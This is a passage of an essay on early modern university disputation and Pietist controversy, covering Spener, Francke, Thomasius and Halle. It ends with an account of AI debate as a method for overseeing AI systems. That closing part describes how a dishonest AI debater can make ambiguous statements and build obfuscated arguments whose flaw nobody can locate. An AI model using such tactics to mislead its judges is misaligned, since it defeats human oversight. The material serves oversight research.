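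The opponent was also arguing against more than one person. According to Marti (2018), in *Disputation und Dissertation in der Frühen Neuzeit und im 19. Jahrhundert*, the praeses (the presiding professor) and the respondent produced most texts in close collaboration. So a successful attack on the theses could embarrass the professor, who sat in the highest seat and could step in to help the defence. The opponent was often a student who would need that professor's goodwill later.

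The historian Marian Füssel has shown that people at early modern universities understood conflicts mainly as conflicts over status. Each man had a rank, and openly competing for a higher one broke the rules of polite society. This made disputation awkward, because it required somebody to object and an objection could look like an insult. When the theology professor at Tartu threw Dau's theses on the floor and complained to the rector, he treated a disagreement about natural law as an offence. Universities needed controversy for teaching, but they had to prevent it from damaging anyone's honour.

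A Dutch quarrel over surveyors' examinations shows how rank and formal status could also affect questions of competence outside the disputation hall. After 1645, Jan Stampioen, who ran a private mathematics school, examined surveyors for the court of Holland. Frans van Schooten the Younger, who taught practical mathematics at Leiden, complained that Stampioen asked Leiden students about difficult points they did not need to know. Stampioen replied that perhaps van Schooten did not teach them well enough. Van Schooten then asked to examine his students himself. The court did not appoint him, for reasons unrelated to how well the students knew mathematics. It did so mainly because he was not a registered surveyor, and partly to avoid offending Stampioen.

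### Attacks on absent scholars

Professors could be much ruder to people who were not present. When two professors attacked each other through their students' disputations, neither had to face the other or risk a public defeat.

A professor could have a student defend theses against a rival at another university, and the rival could then have his own student defend the opposite theses. Each professor would preside at home, with local students as opponents. If both respondents held out, the two universities would have upheld contradictory claims, at least one of them false, and the outcome would have depended on where the disputation took place. A visitor who heard only one of the disputations would have no way to tell that it had.

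Reformers such as Heereboord disliked this kind of attack, as did people who opposed disputation altogether. It was closer to a pamphlet war, but with students presenting the arguments aloud.

### What disputants competed for

A scholar in a dispute needed an adversary, as a knight at a tournament did, and both could come away with a better reputation. An opponent's surrender was not always good news, since a long dispute kept the cause and its defenders in the public eye. In economic competition, people struggle for something scarce, such as customers or money. They need not meet, and a seller would usually be happy to have no rivals. The phrase "competitive argument" can therefore mislead by suggesting that universities ran a market in ideas, where the better claim won and the worse one disappeared.

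It is partly true that scholars were competing for authority, which is scarce because readers will not accept two contradictory accounts. But if both sides gain standing from an unresolved quarrel, neither has much reason to settle it, and they may keep raising objections long after the quarrel has stopped changing anyone's mind.

Universities had economic rivalries but often tried to restrain them. In 1675 the philosophy faculty at Leiden set a minimum fee of 15 guilders for professors' private lectures. When Amsterdam planned its own institution of higher learning around 1630, Leiden took legal action rather than trying to outdo it in teaching, arguing that Leiden's charter forbade another such school in the province.

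Disputations for university posts came closest to competition for a scarce good. Johann Bernhard Merian tried several times to win a chair at Basel and failed. In 1743 he defended a dissertation criticizing contempt for Latin, and when he applied for the chair of rhetoric, he argued that scholars should keep and promote the language. He later joined the Prussian Academy of Sciences and wrote his papers there in French. He may have changed his mind or just followed the Academy's custom, but the theses a candidate defends to get a post are weak evidence of what he believes.

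The term "competitive argument" therefore fits these contests and the attacks on absent rivals, but it fits most exercises and degree disputations poorly. In those, the two sides opposed each other because their roles required it, and the university tried to make sure that everyone kept his rank.

### Whether disputation was in decline

The historian William Clark has a harsher view of the later practice. The University of Chicago Press says his book, *Academic Charisma and the Origins of the Research University*, traces the research university to Protestant Germany, where market forces and bureaucracy produced academics who sought fame through original publications. Clark takes the term "charisma" from the sociologist Max Weber, who used it for authority that comes from a person's exceptional qualities and not from custom or formal rules. According to History News Network's *William Clark*,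 disputation let talented individuals display charisma in the medieval classroom. Clark calls it a "theater of warfare, combat, trial and joust".

It is odd, then, that disputation plays only a small part in Clark's later account. Clark thinks it declined in the early modern period and that its decadence "could not be remedied". Another explanation is that a disputation can make a reputation only if someone can visibly lose, and faculties made sure that nobody of standing lost.

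The claim of irreparable decline is hard to reconcile with research by Marti (1999) and Kevin Chang (2004), both published before Clark's 2006 book. The form and purpose of disputation changed several times between the sixteenth and eighteenth centuries, and scholars kept writing new rules for it. Marti finds that printed practice disputations became very rare only in the second half of the eighteenth century. Printed dissertations continued after most oral disputation had ended, though Greifswald still offered disputing exercises under a classical philologist in the winter of 1874–75.

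Some evidence supports Clark. Marti notes that speaking Latin was sometimes too hard for students even in the seventeenth century, and complaints about their spoken Latin grew sharply in the early nineteenth. A respondent struggling for words cannot do much with a subtle objection. Yet of the tens of thousands of disputations printed in German-speaking countries in the early modern period, fewer than fifty were in German. Universities kept Latin, which marked a man as learned, even though some students argued worse in it.

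Disputation lasted a long time, which counts against Clark's timing but is only weak evidence that it corrected errors. A ceremony that confirmed people's rank could have lasted just as long without correcting any.

### How a contest for rank can expose a bad argument

People protecting their rank have a reason to check their arguments. A professor whose name appeared in the largest type on the title page would not want a student to find a contradiction in his theses in front of colleagues and townspeople, so he would probably remove the weakest claims before printing. In that case the prospect of a disputation improved the text, even if the respondent never lost. Listeners who knew the rules could also notice when a respondent contradicted himself, even if the praeses tried to rescue him.

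The checking was uneven, however. An opponent risked little by catching a fellow student in a slip, but much more by attacking an assumption that a senior professor had taught for twenty years. Nobody was allowed to attack certain principles at all. Arguing from accepted premises can expose a contradiction, but it can't show which of the conflicting claims is false. So if one of the protected principles was false, a true thesis that conflicted with it would fail, and the better the opponent's logic, the more surely it would fail.

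Disputation could still embarrass the authorities. In the twelfth century, the Paris master Peter Abelard collected contradictory opinions of the Church Fathers under the title *Sic et Non* ("Yes and No") and invited others to debate how to reconcile them. History News Network reports that his writings were later condemned and burned, but that students from across Europe still wanted to study with him. His method had exposed the inconsistencies, and the church protected its doctrine through censorship rather than disputation.

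According to *In Defense of Scholasticism*, a short report in The Wilson Quarterly on the historian Alex Novikoff's work, early modern habits of logic and critical thought go back to medieval disputation, and Locke probably owed the scholastics more than he cared to admit. That may well be true, but Locke could have learned to reason by disputing and still have been right that it made people stubborn.

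Samuel Werenfels, professor of rhetoric at Basel, even used disputations to attack academic quarrelling. Between 1688 and 1692 he had students defend seven dissertations against "logomachy", meaning learned disputes over mere words. He proposed that a team of scholars compile a dictionary of the terms that caused such disputes, marking those with no meaning or a confused one and defining the rest as clearly as mathematicians define theirs. Publishers in Germany, Switzerland and the Netherlands reprinted the dissertations throughout the eighteenth century. Werenfels could use disputation to criticise academic quarrelling, but he did so as the professor in charge, and his own students defended his views.

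## What the Pietists thought of debate and what they changed

The Pietists disliked academic quarrelling at least as much as Werenfels did. The two leading Pietists, Spener and Francke, both wrote about religious debate at some length. Most of what they wrote is hard to reconcile with the claim, sometimes made, that the Pietists turned an exercise in defending orthodox theses into an open contest for finding things out. If they had made that change, the decades around 1700 would be a good historical test of whether competitive argument produces knowledge.

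### Spener on religious controversy

The fourth of the six reforms Spener proposed in *Pia Desideria* concerns how Lutherans should treat unbelievers and heretics. In the English text reprinted in Christian History Institute's *From the Archives*, he says Lutherans should first strengthen themselves and their friends in the truth they already know. They then owe those in error their prayers, a good example, a modest but firm explanation of where they are wrong, and the love due to a neighbour. He warns especially against insults and personal insinuations, which undo any good the argument has done.

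Spener wanted to keep disputation. He says that Christ and the apostles had disputed, and that the church would be in the greatest danger if anyone took this weapon away. He quotes the devotional writer Johann Arndt, who held that pure doctrine is maintained "not only by disputation and writing many books" but also by repentance and holiness. Christian History Institute's summary of his proposal, that truth is established through repentance and a holy life and not in disputes, is stronger than what he wrote.

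Spener says the "sole and entire purpose" of a proper disputation is to defend true teaching and refute the opinions opposed to it, so that human reason can recognise which of them agrees with the word of God. The good disputant therefore knows beforehand which side is right, and Spener does not consider that he might learn from the debate that he was wrong. He differs from the bad disputant in his motives and manners. Spener complains that disputants often have no interest in the "investigation and discovery of truth" and want to hold on to whatever they have once asserted, look clever and beat the opponent by any means. Locke published much the same complaint eighteen years later.

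Spener thought that even a successful argument could only bring someone to agree with a doctrine, which falls far short of faith. He also took from John's Gospel the principle that only a person willing to do God's will can be sure that a teaching comes from God. On that principle, a devout cobbler is better placed to judge a doctrine than a godless theologian with a valid syllogism. Nor can a listener safely decide who is right from the arguments alone, which are most of what a disputation gives him.

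Spener's fifth proposal, on the training of pastors, was that candidates should be true Christians and should study the Bible and practise devotion in small groups. *Daraus der Lärm des Pietismi entstanden* (Peters, 1997) reports that Spener believed any reform of the church had to start with the clergy, so he waited anxiously to hear what the theology faculties thought of his book. Most of them approved of it, but in the years that followed none set up the kind of group he wanted.

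Distrust of religious argument predated the Pietists. Since the sixteenth century, writers had complained that controversies left both sides unreconciled, fed personal vanity and unsettled ordinary believers (Gloning 2013, *August Hermann Franckes frühe Streitschriften 1689-1694*). Spener could already cite a long list of authorities who agreed with him.

### The Leipzig Bible classes

Francke's teaching at Leipzig began conventionally. After qualifying as a lecturer in 1685, he taught courses mainly on the Old Testament, and in 1686 he helped to found the Collegium philobiblicum, a society in which young graduates practised the biblical languages. The theology professors Johann Benedikt Carpzov and Valentin Alberti, later his chief opponents, supported this work. According to Erhard Peschke, who edited Francke's polemical writings as *Streitschriften* (Francke, 1981), Carpzov had suggested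 founding the society. Peschke also warns against imagining Lutheran orthodoxy before Spener as a dead and uniform system, a picture that comes from the Pietists and from Enlightenment writers.

Francke left Leipzig in 1687, underwent a religious conversion at Lüneburg, and spent two months in Dresden with Spener, who was by then chief court preacher to the Elector of Saxony. After Francke returned in February 1689, his classes concentrated on what a biblical passage meant for the reader's own life. He taught partly in German and allowed free discussion. More and more students came, along with some townspeople and craftsmen.

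At the end of August the theology faculty forbade him to lecture on biblical subjects. He instead announced a course on Jakob Thomasius's theory of the emotions, which, according to Peters, soon became indistinguishable from his earlier Bible classes. He also rented a room from a baker and taught the Letter of James there to an audience that included craftsmen and women. Around this time, people in the movement began to speak contemptuously of studying philosophy and of academic disputations, which Peters treats as a sign that the movement was becoming more radical.

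It is hard to say how many of them felt that way. In his 1697 history of the affair, Spener blamed the disorder on the ill-considered zeal of a few young people, but Peters shows that this account is partisan. Spener played down his influence over Francke and left out Francke's later visits to Dresden and his alliance with Christian Thomasius. Still, it would be odd for people who despised disputation to try to make it a better method of inquiry.

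The complaints led to an official investigation. The theology faculty questioned Francke and his followers and wrote an opinion. It could not show that Francke had taught false doctrine, but it insisted that the young lecturers were not blameless and must stop. At first the Saxon government did nothing. Then Francke wrote a sharp defence of himself, the *Apologia*, and Thomasius supported him with a legal opinion. At the government's request, the faculty answered both in February 1690 and again demanded a ban on Pietist classes and private religious meetings. By then townspeople were holding devotional meetings of their own, and on 10 March the government imposed the ban. It did not affect Francke, who had already gone to Lübeck on family business.

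The faculty had been both a party to the quarrel and the body that examined the accused. Peters agrees with Spener that the faculty knowingly exceeded its powers. The government eventually settled the practical question by decree, but nobody had shown whether the classes made better pastors.

The quarrel then moved into print. At Whitsun 1691 a text probably written by Carpzov, issued on the authority of the university's rector, attacked the Pietists and Francke in particular. Francke, now a pastor in Erfurt, replied with a pamphlet, which the Leipzig authorities confiscated. The Erfurt council dismissed him that September. At Halle his main opponent was the clergyman Albrecht Christian Roth. Roth published an attack on one of Francke's sermons, although the Elector of Brandenburg had forbidden it, and then fled to Leipzig. A government commission arranged a settlement, and on 18 December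 1692 the clergy announced from every pulpit that the two parties were at peace.

The peace was local. In 1705 Johann Friedrich Mayer, a professor at Greifswald, used a disputation to blame the whole Pietist movement for the excesses of one ecstatic sect. Francke answered him in print in 1706 and 1707. Peschke judged that all this fighting purified nothing, and that it only hardened the two sides' positions without helping either understand the other.

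### When silence counted as defeat

Gloning explains that a writer in a printed controversy had to answer every charge within a certain time, and any he left unanswered counted as lost. The writer also risked his honour and his reputation for competence. Francke complained that when he kept quiet for a while, his enemies boasted that they had silenced him.

The rule came from university disputations. Fritz (2006), in *Communication Principles For Controversies*, describes its strictest form, in which a writer had to answer all of his opponent's points, and only those, in their original order. This stopped writers from skipping the objection that most damaged their case. Readers could use the rule to judge whether a reply was complete and to decide who had won, since a writer who failed to answer point by point lost.

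In a hall, time limited how many points an opponent could raise, but a pamphleteer could raise as many as he liked. Suppose he prints forty charges, one serious and the rest petty. If unanswered charges count as proved, a defender who fully answers only the serious one loses thirty-nine points to one. If he answers all forty, his readers may never find the answer that matters. The rule therefore rewards whoever has the most time and paper, and a charge may count as proved just because nobody thought it worth a reply.

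Writers at the time complained about this rule. Fritz gives the example of the Protestant theologian Osiander, who in 1586 told his two Jesuit opponents that several of their points were irrelevant but that he would answer them anyway, in case they said he had not read them or could not refute them. The rule made pamphlets long and dull, and answering so many worthless points put writers in a bad temper. It also made new ideas awkward to introduce, because they had to fit into the opponents' list of topics.

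The rule that the respondent did not bear the burden of proof also carried over from disputation, and it could be just as useful to defenders of established doctrine. As late as 1778, the Hamburg pastor Melchior Goeze claimed the respondent's role in his quarrel with the dramatist Gotthold Ephraim Lessing. He argued that he was defending what people generally accepted.

### Why Francke answered only some of the points

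Francke gave his reasons for avoiding controversy at the beginning of the *Verantwortung* ("Reply") of 1694. He wrote that Christians may defend themselves in print, but that silence is best unless something forces them to speak. People read such defences for entertainment, he argued, and the accusers then repeat the old accusations. A reply also spreads a slander further, whereas many slanders die out if left alone. He added that polemics settle nothing and that a pastor has better things to do than read and write them. He printed a devotional text with the *Verantwortung*, remarking that this was a better use of the space.

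So Francke answered only selected points and told readers that he was doing so. In answering Roth, he promised to list thirty-six falsehoods in Roth's account of events, and added that he did not accept the rest as true. He said his reply to the Leipzig attack of 1691 covered only the most important points and showed that the attack contained forty-one untruths. Gloning had only one of the opposing pamphlets to compare with Francke's, so his study cannot show whether these counts were fair.

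Many of Francke's objections to controversy were practical, and someone who wanted better debates could have shared them. His most basic objection was that controversy was not a suitable way to seek truth. Gloning finds that Francke thought this because he believed he already possessed truth and enlightenment. Francke wrote that whoever opposed him was really opposing God, and that he knew he was on the right path in both doctrine and life. Gloning considers this a striking departure from many early modern ideas of controversy, which treated it as a way to find the truth and advance knowledge. On this point Francke was further from that ideal than Heereboord, who had defended disputation half a century earlier.

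Peschke traces Francke's certainty to his conversion, an experience Francke could date and did not think anyone could refute. In Peschke's account, the struggle over points of dogma gave way to a struggle for a truth that conversion had made certain. This was a change from orthodox controversy, but it gave Francke no reason to expect that an opponent could correct him.

Francke's own polemics show that he could still argue well. One pamphlet accused Spener of trying to introduce a kind of Quakerism, and of winning young people, including Francke, over to his way of thinking for that purpose. Francke denied that Spener had any such aim, said that nobody had proved it, and pointed to Spener's constant zeal for pure Lutheran teaching. He argued that if there was no plan, Spener could not have recruited anyone for it. He added that he would think it no disgrace to share Spener's way of thinking,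 and wished his enemies shared it too.

A well-trained respondent would also have issued the denial and demanded proof. The last remark is less sound because, as Gloning notes, the accusers used "his way of thinking" to mean Quakerism, while Francke used it to mean Spener's teaching as he himself understood it. An alert opponent in a disputation would have asked him to distinguish the two meanings.

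At other times Francke left no room for objections. When some critics granted that the church needed improvement but disliked the Pietists' methods, he called this open hypocrisy. He wrote that the world had never approved of Christ's and the apostles' methods either, and that the devil soon finds fault with the method when he sees that he is losing ground. By this reasoning, any criticism of the Bible classes was further evidence that they were doing good. Yet the critics had asked a sensible question, and looking at how the students turned out could have helped answer it.

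Francke did not give up the traditional form either. He organised much of the *Verantwortung* of 1694 point by point, quoting a charge and then answering it. *The pamphlet and its alternatives around 1700* classes his 1707 reply to Mayer as a pamphlet in the traditional style, and treats open letters to sympathisers and polemical sermons as the alternatives. Both alternatives suited Francke, who disliked controversy, because their audiences were unlikely to argue back, but neither gave the opponent a better hearing than a pamphlet did.

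### Gierl's thesis

The Pietists may still have changed scholarly argument without meaning to. In *Pietismus und Aufklärung*, Gierl (1997) connects their quarrels with a reform of scholarly communication at the end of the seventeenth century, a thesis he summarizes in the article *De la croyance religieuse à la croyance scientifique* (Gierl, 1998).

In Gierl's account, seventeenth-century churches saw protecting their dogma as protecting their identity, so they set detailed, binding rules for how scholars and theologians should behave in a conflict. A theologian who met false teaching had a duty to refute it and, if he could, to silence the teacher. These rules became one of the main subjects of dispute in the Pietist controversy, from about 1690 to 1720. The Pietists won room to express themselves, and the early Enlightenment built on this to develop ways of handling knowledge that were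 meant to make it grow. Gierl insists that the practice of conflict, rather than ideas, brought this about.

This is the best support for the common story, but it also changes that story a good deal. Francke needed the right to answer a charge in his own way, or to leave it unanswered, because his opponents were trying to get him dismissed. He could fight for that right without believing that open argument leads to truth. He helped to win a freedom that other people could then use for purposes he did not share.

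Gloning thinks, for example, that selective reply, the practice of answering only chosen points, became established and, together with the rise of journals, gradually changed religious controversy. Writers became freer to choose their topics, and principles of fair dealing grew stronger. But traditional procedures persisted throughout the eighteenth century, so he describes the result as a wider range of options rather than the replacement of one system by another.

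Fritz observes that seventeenth-century pamphleteers often praised brevity but rarely practised it. When controversies moved into journals, which gave each side less space, writers had to be brief, and new forms such as the short critical notice and the review appeared. Christian meekness and courtly manners both encouraged writers to be polite, though theologians had long allowed themselves harsher attacks on heretics. A writer's claim to fair treatment could therefore depend on whether his opponents had succeeded in labelling him a heretic.

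The Pietists were not responsible for the journals themselves. The *Acta Eruditorum*, the Leipzig journal in which Leibniz attacked Descartes's measure of force, began publication in 1682, seven years before the trouble over Francke's classes. It is also unclear whether the new forms made verdicts more reliable. A short reply to the main objection is easier to judge than three hundred pages covering every point, but a writer who chooses which points to address can leave out one he cannot answer.

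### Christian Thomasius and eclecticism

Christian Thomasius fits the description of a truth-seeking reformer much better than Francke does, but contemporaries did not separate the two men as historians now do. Sträter points out in *Halle als ein Zentrum des Pietismus* that the term "early Enlightenment" did not exist in the 1690s. Thomasius had been driven out of Leipzig for defending the Pietists there, so the orthodox clergy of Halle regarded him as the first Pietist to arrive in their city.

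Thomasius's first major disputation there, in 1690, was titled *De felicitate subditorum Brandenburgicorum*, "On the happiness of Brandenburg's subjects". It praised Spener and the Elector's church policy. Sträter calls it a deliberate provocation of the local clergy, who fiercely opposed the planned university, and Thomasius was pleased with the uproar. The disputation was a good way to annoy his enemies and please his new ruler, but it was clearly not an impartial inquiry into whether Brandenburg's subjects were happy.

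The stronger case for Thomasius rests on his eclecticism, the programme of choosing the best-supported claims from all schools instead of defending a single school. He drew on Johann Christoph Sturm, a mathematician and physicist at Altdorf near Nuremberg. On this view, a sectarian follows the authorities of his school, while an eclectic selects from what others have found, tests it, and adds ideas of his own. A respondent who had to defend his professor's theses was in the sectarian's position, at least until the session ended.

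Thomasius also wanted to train students' judgement, and mocked pedants who overloaded their memories. From 1688 he published a monthly journal in which invented characters discussed new books, often very sharply. He held that believers should decide religious disputes according to their own conscience. If people accepted that, a theologian could still tell an opponent he was wrong, but would find it much harder to have him treated as a heretic.

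These practices aimed at truth, but few of them involved competitive debate. An eclectic can work alone from books, because he needs to know the opposing arguments but doesn't need anyone to win. In the journal, one author wrote every side of the argument, as Leibniz did in the appendix to the *Theodicy*, so the opposition was only as strong as Thomasius chose to make it.

The Pietists shared some of this programme. Marti and Marti-Weissenbach (2019), in *Traditionsbewusstsein und Aufbruch*, note that Pietists and early Enlightenment writers both attacked the "prejudice of authority", the habit of believing something because a respected person has said it. Their targets were medieval scholasticism, dogmatic Aristotelianism and the Catholic attitude they associated with both. The same volume discusses a preaching course by the Halle Pietist Johann Daniel Herrnschmidt and classes his theory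 as a form of early Enlightenment eclecticism. Herrnschmidt, who claimed to offer something new, combined a rhetoric centred on logic with an interest in emotion drawn from Francke's way of interpreting the Bible.

So a Pietist could also be an eclectic, at least in a subject like preaching. The Pietists questioned authority much less in doctrine. When Francke explained his views on visions and revelations in 1692, he made an ordinary argument from authority by citing Luther in support.

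### Disputations at Halle

Professors at the new university at Halle, where the Pietists had their best chance to replace the old kind of disputation, held disputations from the start and for familiar purposes. Paul Anton, who had been one of the leaders of the Leipzig Bible classes and became a theology professor at Halle, produced an influential textbook on preaching, *Elementa homiletica*. It first appeared, under another title, as the text of a disputation. Anton was thus using disputation to introduce teaching material, much as Mancelius had done at Tartu in 1633.

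Colleagues in other subjects did the same. Christoph Cellarius, professor of rhetoric and history, had students defend the list of ancient authors that he thought future teachers should read. In 1693 Johann Peter Ludewig presided over a disputation titled as a comparison of Plato's Academy with the new one at Halle, but the text was a learned study of the Academy's building, with almost nothing about Halle. According to Marti and Marti-Weissenbach, Ludewig thought historical objectivity depended on the evidence in the footnotes, which is a respectable way to establish a fact and doesn't involve an opponent.

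Disputants' remarks about novelty are better evidence of a changed attitude. Marti and Marti-Weissenbach find that writers of short academic texts at Halle argued unusually vigorously over whether to keep to tradition or break with it, and took a wider range of positions than their counterparts at other German-speaking universities. Some medical candidates advertised the originality of their subject. Others, even in the second half of the eighteenth century, remained modest so that nobody could accuse them of chasing fame. In a 1752 dissertation on the connection between gout and stones in the kidney and bladder, the author wrote that it seemed almost impossible to add anything new, and preferred to connect truths already known.

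Universities had probably changed somewhat if candidates now boasted of originality instead of defending rehashed material. But a candidate could claim originality before any opponent had spoken, and none of these examples shows an objection leading somebody to correct a thesis. The examples also come from medicine, where physicians had been relying more on experience and less on ancient authority since before the Pietists.

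### How far the claim holds

Pietists mostly did not want to turn disputation into a competitive search for truth. Spener wanted fewer and kinder disputes in defence of a truth he already accepted, and Francke preferred to avoid them. They may have contributed to such a search anyway, if Gierl is right that their struggle for freedom to speak helped later scholars argue more freely. The new practices developed alongside the old ones. Pietists also did not always give others the freedom they had wanted for themselves, and theologians at Halle later helped get the philosopher Christian Wolff expelled.

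This verdict rests mainly on Spener's programme, Francke's polemics and a few Halle texts, and evidence from the classroom could change it. Pupils at Francke's schools may have practised arguing in ways that his pamphlets do not reflect. Johann Franz Buddeus taught at Halle, and Joachim Lange joined its theology faculty in 1709, as Peters records. If either of them taught students to dispute to discover something, or to give up a thesis when an objection succeeded, the claim would be stronger for the second generation of Pietists than for the founders.

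## The case for using debate to oversee AI systems

Spener did not think a listener could safely decide who was right from the arguments alone. The researchers who proposed AI debate hope to make that possible by choosing rules under which a judge who knows less than the debaters will still tend to pick the right answer. Their case rests mainly on mathematical proofs. These have improved much since 2018, but each depends on assumptions about the debaters, the judge and the kind of argument.

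### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) addresses the problem of training AI systems when their answers are too complicated for people to judge. People can train a system by showing it what to do. If they can't perform a task themselves, they can often still judge the result, as a spectator can judge a backflip. But a person reading a long plan may miss the one flaw that matters. The researchers, then at OpenAI, suggested training a second system to point out such flaws. The second system might be wrong too, so the first needs a chance to reply, and so on.

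They turned this into a game:

1. Both systems receive the same question.
2. Each gives an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the system that said the most useful true things.
5. Whatever the winner gains, the loser loses, and training adjusts both systems to win more often.

Their example is the question of where to go on holiday. Two AI systems, usually called Alice and Bob, answer "Alaska" and "Bali". Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice says that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped listening too early could easily have chosen wrongly, so the debate should continue until one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind.

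The debaters have to stick to a single line of argument. If Alice has argued for Alaska over Bali and then proposes Hawaii, she loses, because she has in effect admitted that Bali is better than Alaska. A debater also needs to refute only one of the opponent's points, whereas a pamphleteer in Francke's day had to answer them all. Neither system has to defend an assigned answer, and both may give the same one. After training, people can skip the debate and take the system's first answer to a question.

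The case for debate depends on the assumption that, in a debate, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, a dishonest system will usually lose to one that exposes its lies, and training both to win will push both towards honesty. Otherwise, the same training will produce skilled liars. Irving and colleagues admitted that training a very capable system to be convincing sounds dangerous. They considered rewarding both systems whenever both seemed honest, but the systems could then agree on the same lie.

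They thought the assumption should be tested separately for each kind of question and judge. OpenAI's announcement *AI safety via debate* (2018) compared the judge to a jury listening to expert witnesses. It also warned that people might be poor judges, either because they could not follow even the simplest point in dispute or because they would believe whatever they wanted to.

### How much a weak judge could check

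The main theoretical argument comes from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the computing time and memory they require. A "polynomial-time" judge is one whose work grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, which in practice means a judge with modest abilities.

Such a judge can solve some problems unaided and can check solutions to others, such as a completed sudoku, even if those solutions were very hard to find. Problems whose solutions are easy to check make up the class NP, and they are the most that a judge can handle by looking at answers directly. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes working out perfect play in any board game with a limited number of moves, and computer scientists generally believe it is far larger than NP.

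Irving and colleagues showed that with perfect debaters, a polynomial-time judge can decide any question in PSPACE. If one debater, Alice, makes a single statement before the judge decides, her answer stands if *there is* a statement that convinces the judge, which is the NP case. If her opponent, Bob, may reply, her answer stands if there is a statement that convinces the judge *whatever* Bob replies. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "whatever". When the number of turns can grow with the length of the question, these chains can express every problem in PSPACE.

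The judge sees only one of the many possible debates. But if both sides always make their best move, that debate reaches the same result as examining every possible reply. Similarly, an amateur Go player cannot tell whether a champion's opening move is good, but can count the score after two champions finish the game.

Irving and colleagues called these results analogies. The theorem gives the debaters unlimited computing power and replaces the human judge with an algorithm.

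### Narrowing a calculation to one step

One of their examples, counting prime numbers, also works on a small scale. Suppose the question is how many primes are below 16, and Alice answers seven. The correct answer is six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Alice must then say how many primes lie in each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to seven. Bob picks the half whose count he says is wrong, Alice divides that half again, and they continue until a single number is left.

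| Range in dispute | Alice's total | How Alice divides it | Bob challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 7 | 4 in 0–7 and 3 in 8–15 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 3 | 2 in 8–11 and 1 in 12–15 | 8–11 |
| 8–11 | 2 | 1 in 8–9 and 1 in 10–11 | 8–9 |
| 8–9 | 1 | 0 at 8 and 1 at 9 | 9 |

Alice is now committed to claiming that 9 is prime. The judge sees that 9 is 3 × 3, and Alice loses. If her total is wrong, at least one of her halves must be wrong too, so she can choose where to put the error but can't remove it. If she had said six and divided it honestly, Bob would have had nothing to challenge.

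The judge did four additions and checked one number. Doubling the range adds one round, so a range of about a million takes twenty rounds and one of about a billion takes thirty. The same method works for any long calculation without random steps. Alice states the result at the halfway point, Bob says which half contains the mistake, and they repeat this until they disagree about a single step. Leibniz's exchange on evil also narrowed quickly, but it ended at a claim that nobody could check.

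Arguments in words are harder to divide. Irving and colleagues imagined a dispute over a mathematical proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. The debaters might reduce it to one inference that the judge can check by its form, without knowing what the terms mean. The researchers expected readers to find this unsettling and were not sure people could do it reliably. They also worried about conclusions that depend on weighing many pieces of evidence, since a debate follows only one piece to the end.

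In the example with primes, Bob also had to know which half was wrong every time. That is easy with sixteen numbers, but with a range too large for anyone to count, he might know that Alice's total was false and still not know where the error was.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

This difficulty arose in practice when Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), tested debate with human debaters and judges on physics questions. They first encountered ordinary tricks, which they were able to design rules against. For example, a dishonest debater would make an ambiguous statement and decide later what it had meant. Their remedy for AI debaters was to save a copy of the system when it made the statement. The opponent could then question the copy, which could not choose the most convenient meaning because it would not know how the debate had developed since.

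Researchers found no remedy for what they called obfuscated arguments. These are long arguments for a false conclusion in which both debaters know there is a mistake somewhere, but neither can find it.

Suppose, for example, that Alice claims a large number is prime, meaning it has no factors other than itself and 1, when it is actually the product of two enormous primes. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Both debaters can quickly test whether the number is prime, so Bob knows that Alice is wrong about at least one range. To say which, he would have to find a factor, and no known method can do that quickly. If he guesses, Alice divides the range he picked into ten smaller ones, and he will almost certainly end up challenging a true claim.

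Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would fool judges for long, because they could learn to distrust arguments of that type. The misleading arguments in the physics debates were harder to spot, and Barnes and Christiano worked out a general method for constructing them. The dishonest debater looks for a supporting claim that would probably be true if the false answer were right, and has about an even chance of being true otherwise. The debater asserts it and repeats the process. After ten such claims, about five will be false, which is enough to support a wrong answer, and the debater does not know which ones.

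The judge can't reject arguments for being long, because honest ones are often long too. Barnes and Christiano mapped out two honest arguments, one with about thirty separate claims and the other with more than twenty, and much of each was still to be filled in. A dishonest opponent could say that such an argument must contain a mistake, without saying where. An honest debater facing an obfuscated argument says the same thing. The judge therefore can't rely on always believing the side presenting the argument, which lets false answers win, or on always believing the critic, which makes true answers lose.

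Checking steps at random does not help much. If one step in a thousand is wrong, a judge who checks ten has a 1 per cent chance of finding it. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people may be able to trust only arguments short enough, or robust enough, for random checks to find a flaw. In complexity terms, this limits the judge to problems in a class called MA, roughly NP with a checker who can also toss coins, which is far less than debate originally promised.

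*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) offered a partial solution. In its game, the side arguing for the correct answer can expect the larger reward even if its computing time is limited. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form people can check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the written argument can be far too long for an AI system to produce, even when the system's calculation was short.

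### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) makes Bob's task easier by having him estimate how likely each claim is to be true instead of finding the false one.

Alice, the "prover", breaks her answer into a few smaller claims, and Bob, the "estimator", assigns probabilities to them. Alice then picks a claim whose probability she thinks is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low. She breaks that claim into smaller ones, and Bob estimates their probabilities. If his new estimates don't fit his earlier one, Alice gains if she predicted the direction of the error correctly and loses if she didn't. In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's new estimates.

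Suppose Alice and Bob are debating an argument with ten claims, one of them false, and neither can tell which. Bob says that exactly one claim is false and that each is equally likely to be false, so he gives every claim a 90 per cent chance of being true while still rejecting the conclusion. Alice picks a claim, says that 90 per cent is too low, and a judge checks it. She gains 0.1 if the claim is true, which happens nine times out of ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false, so on average she gains nothing. Hiding the flaw from Bob doesn't help her, because she can't find it either.

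Alice can also earn a reward at the start, and her chance of getting it rises with the probability Bob assigns to her answer. If she can't profit later from mistakes in his estimates, she can expect to earn only this reward. She then does best by giving answers that a good estimator would consider likely, which are mostly the correct ones.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest Alice with the right kind of argument can expect a positive reward in this game against any Bob. They also proved that for any dishonest Alice, some Bob with only moderately more computing power than she has can keep her average reward low.

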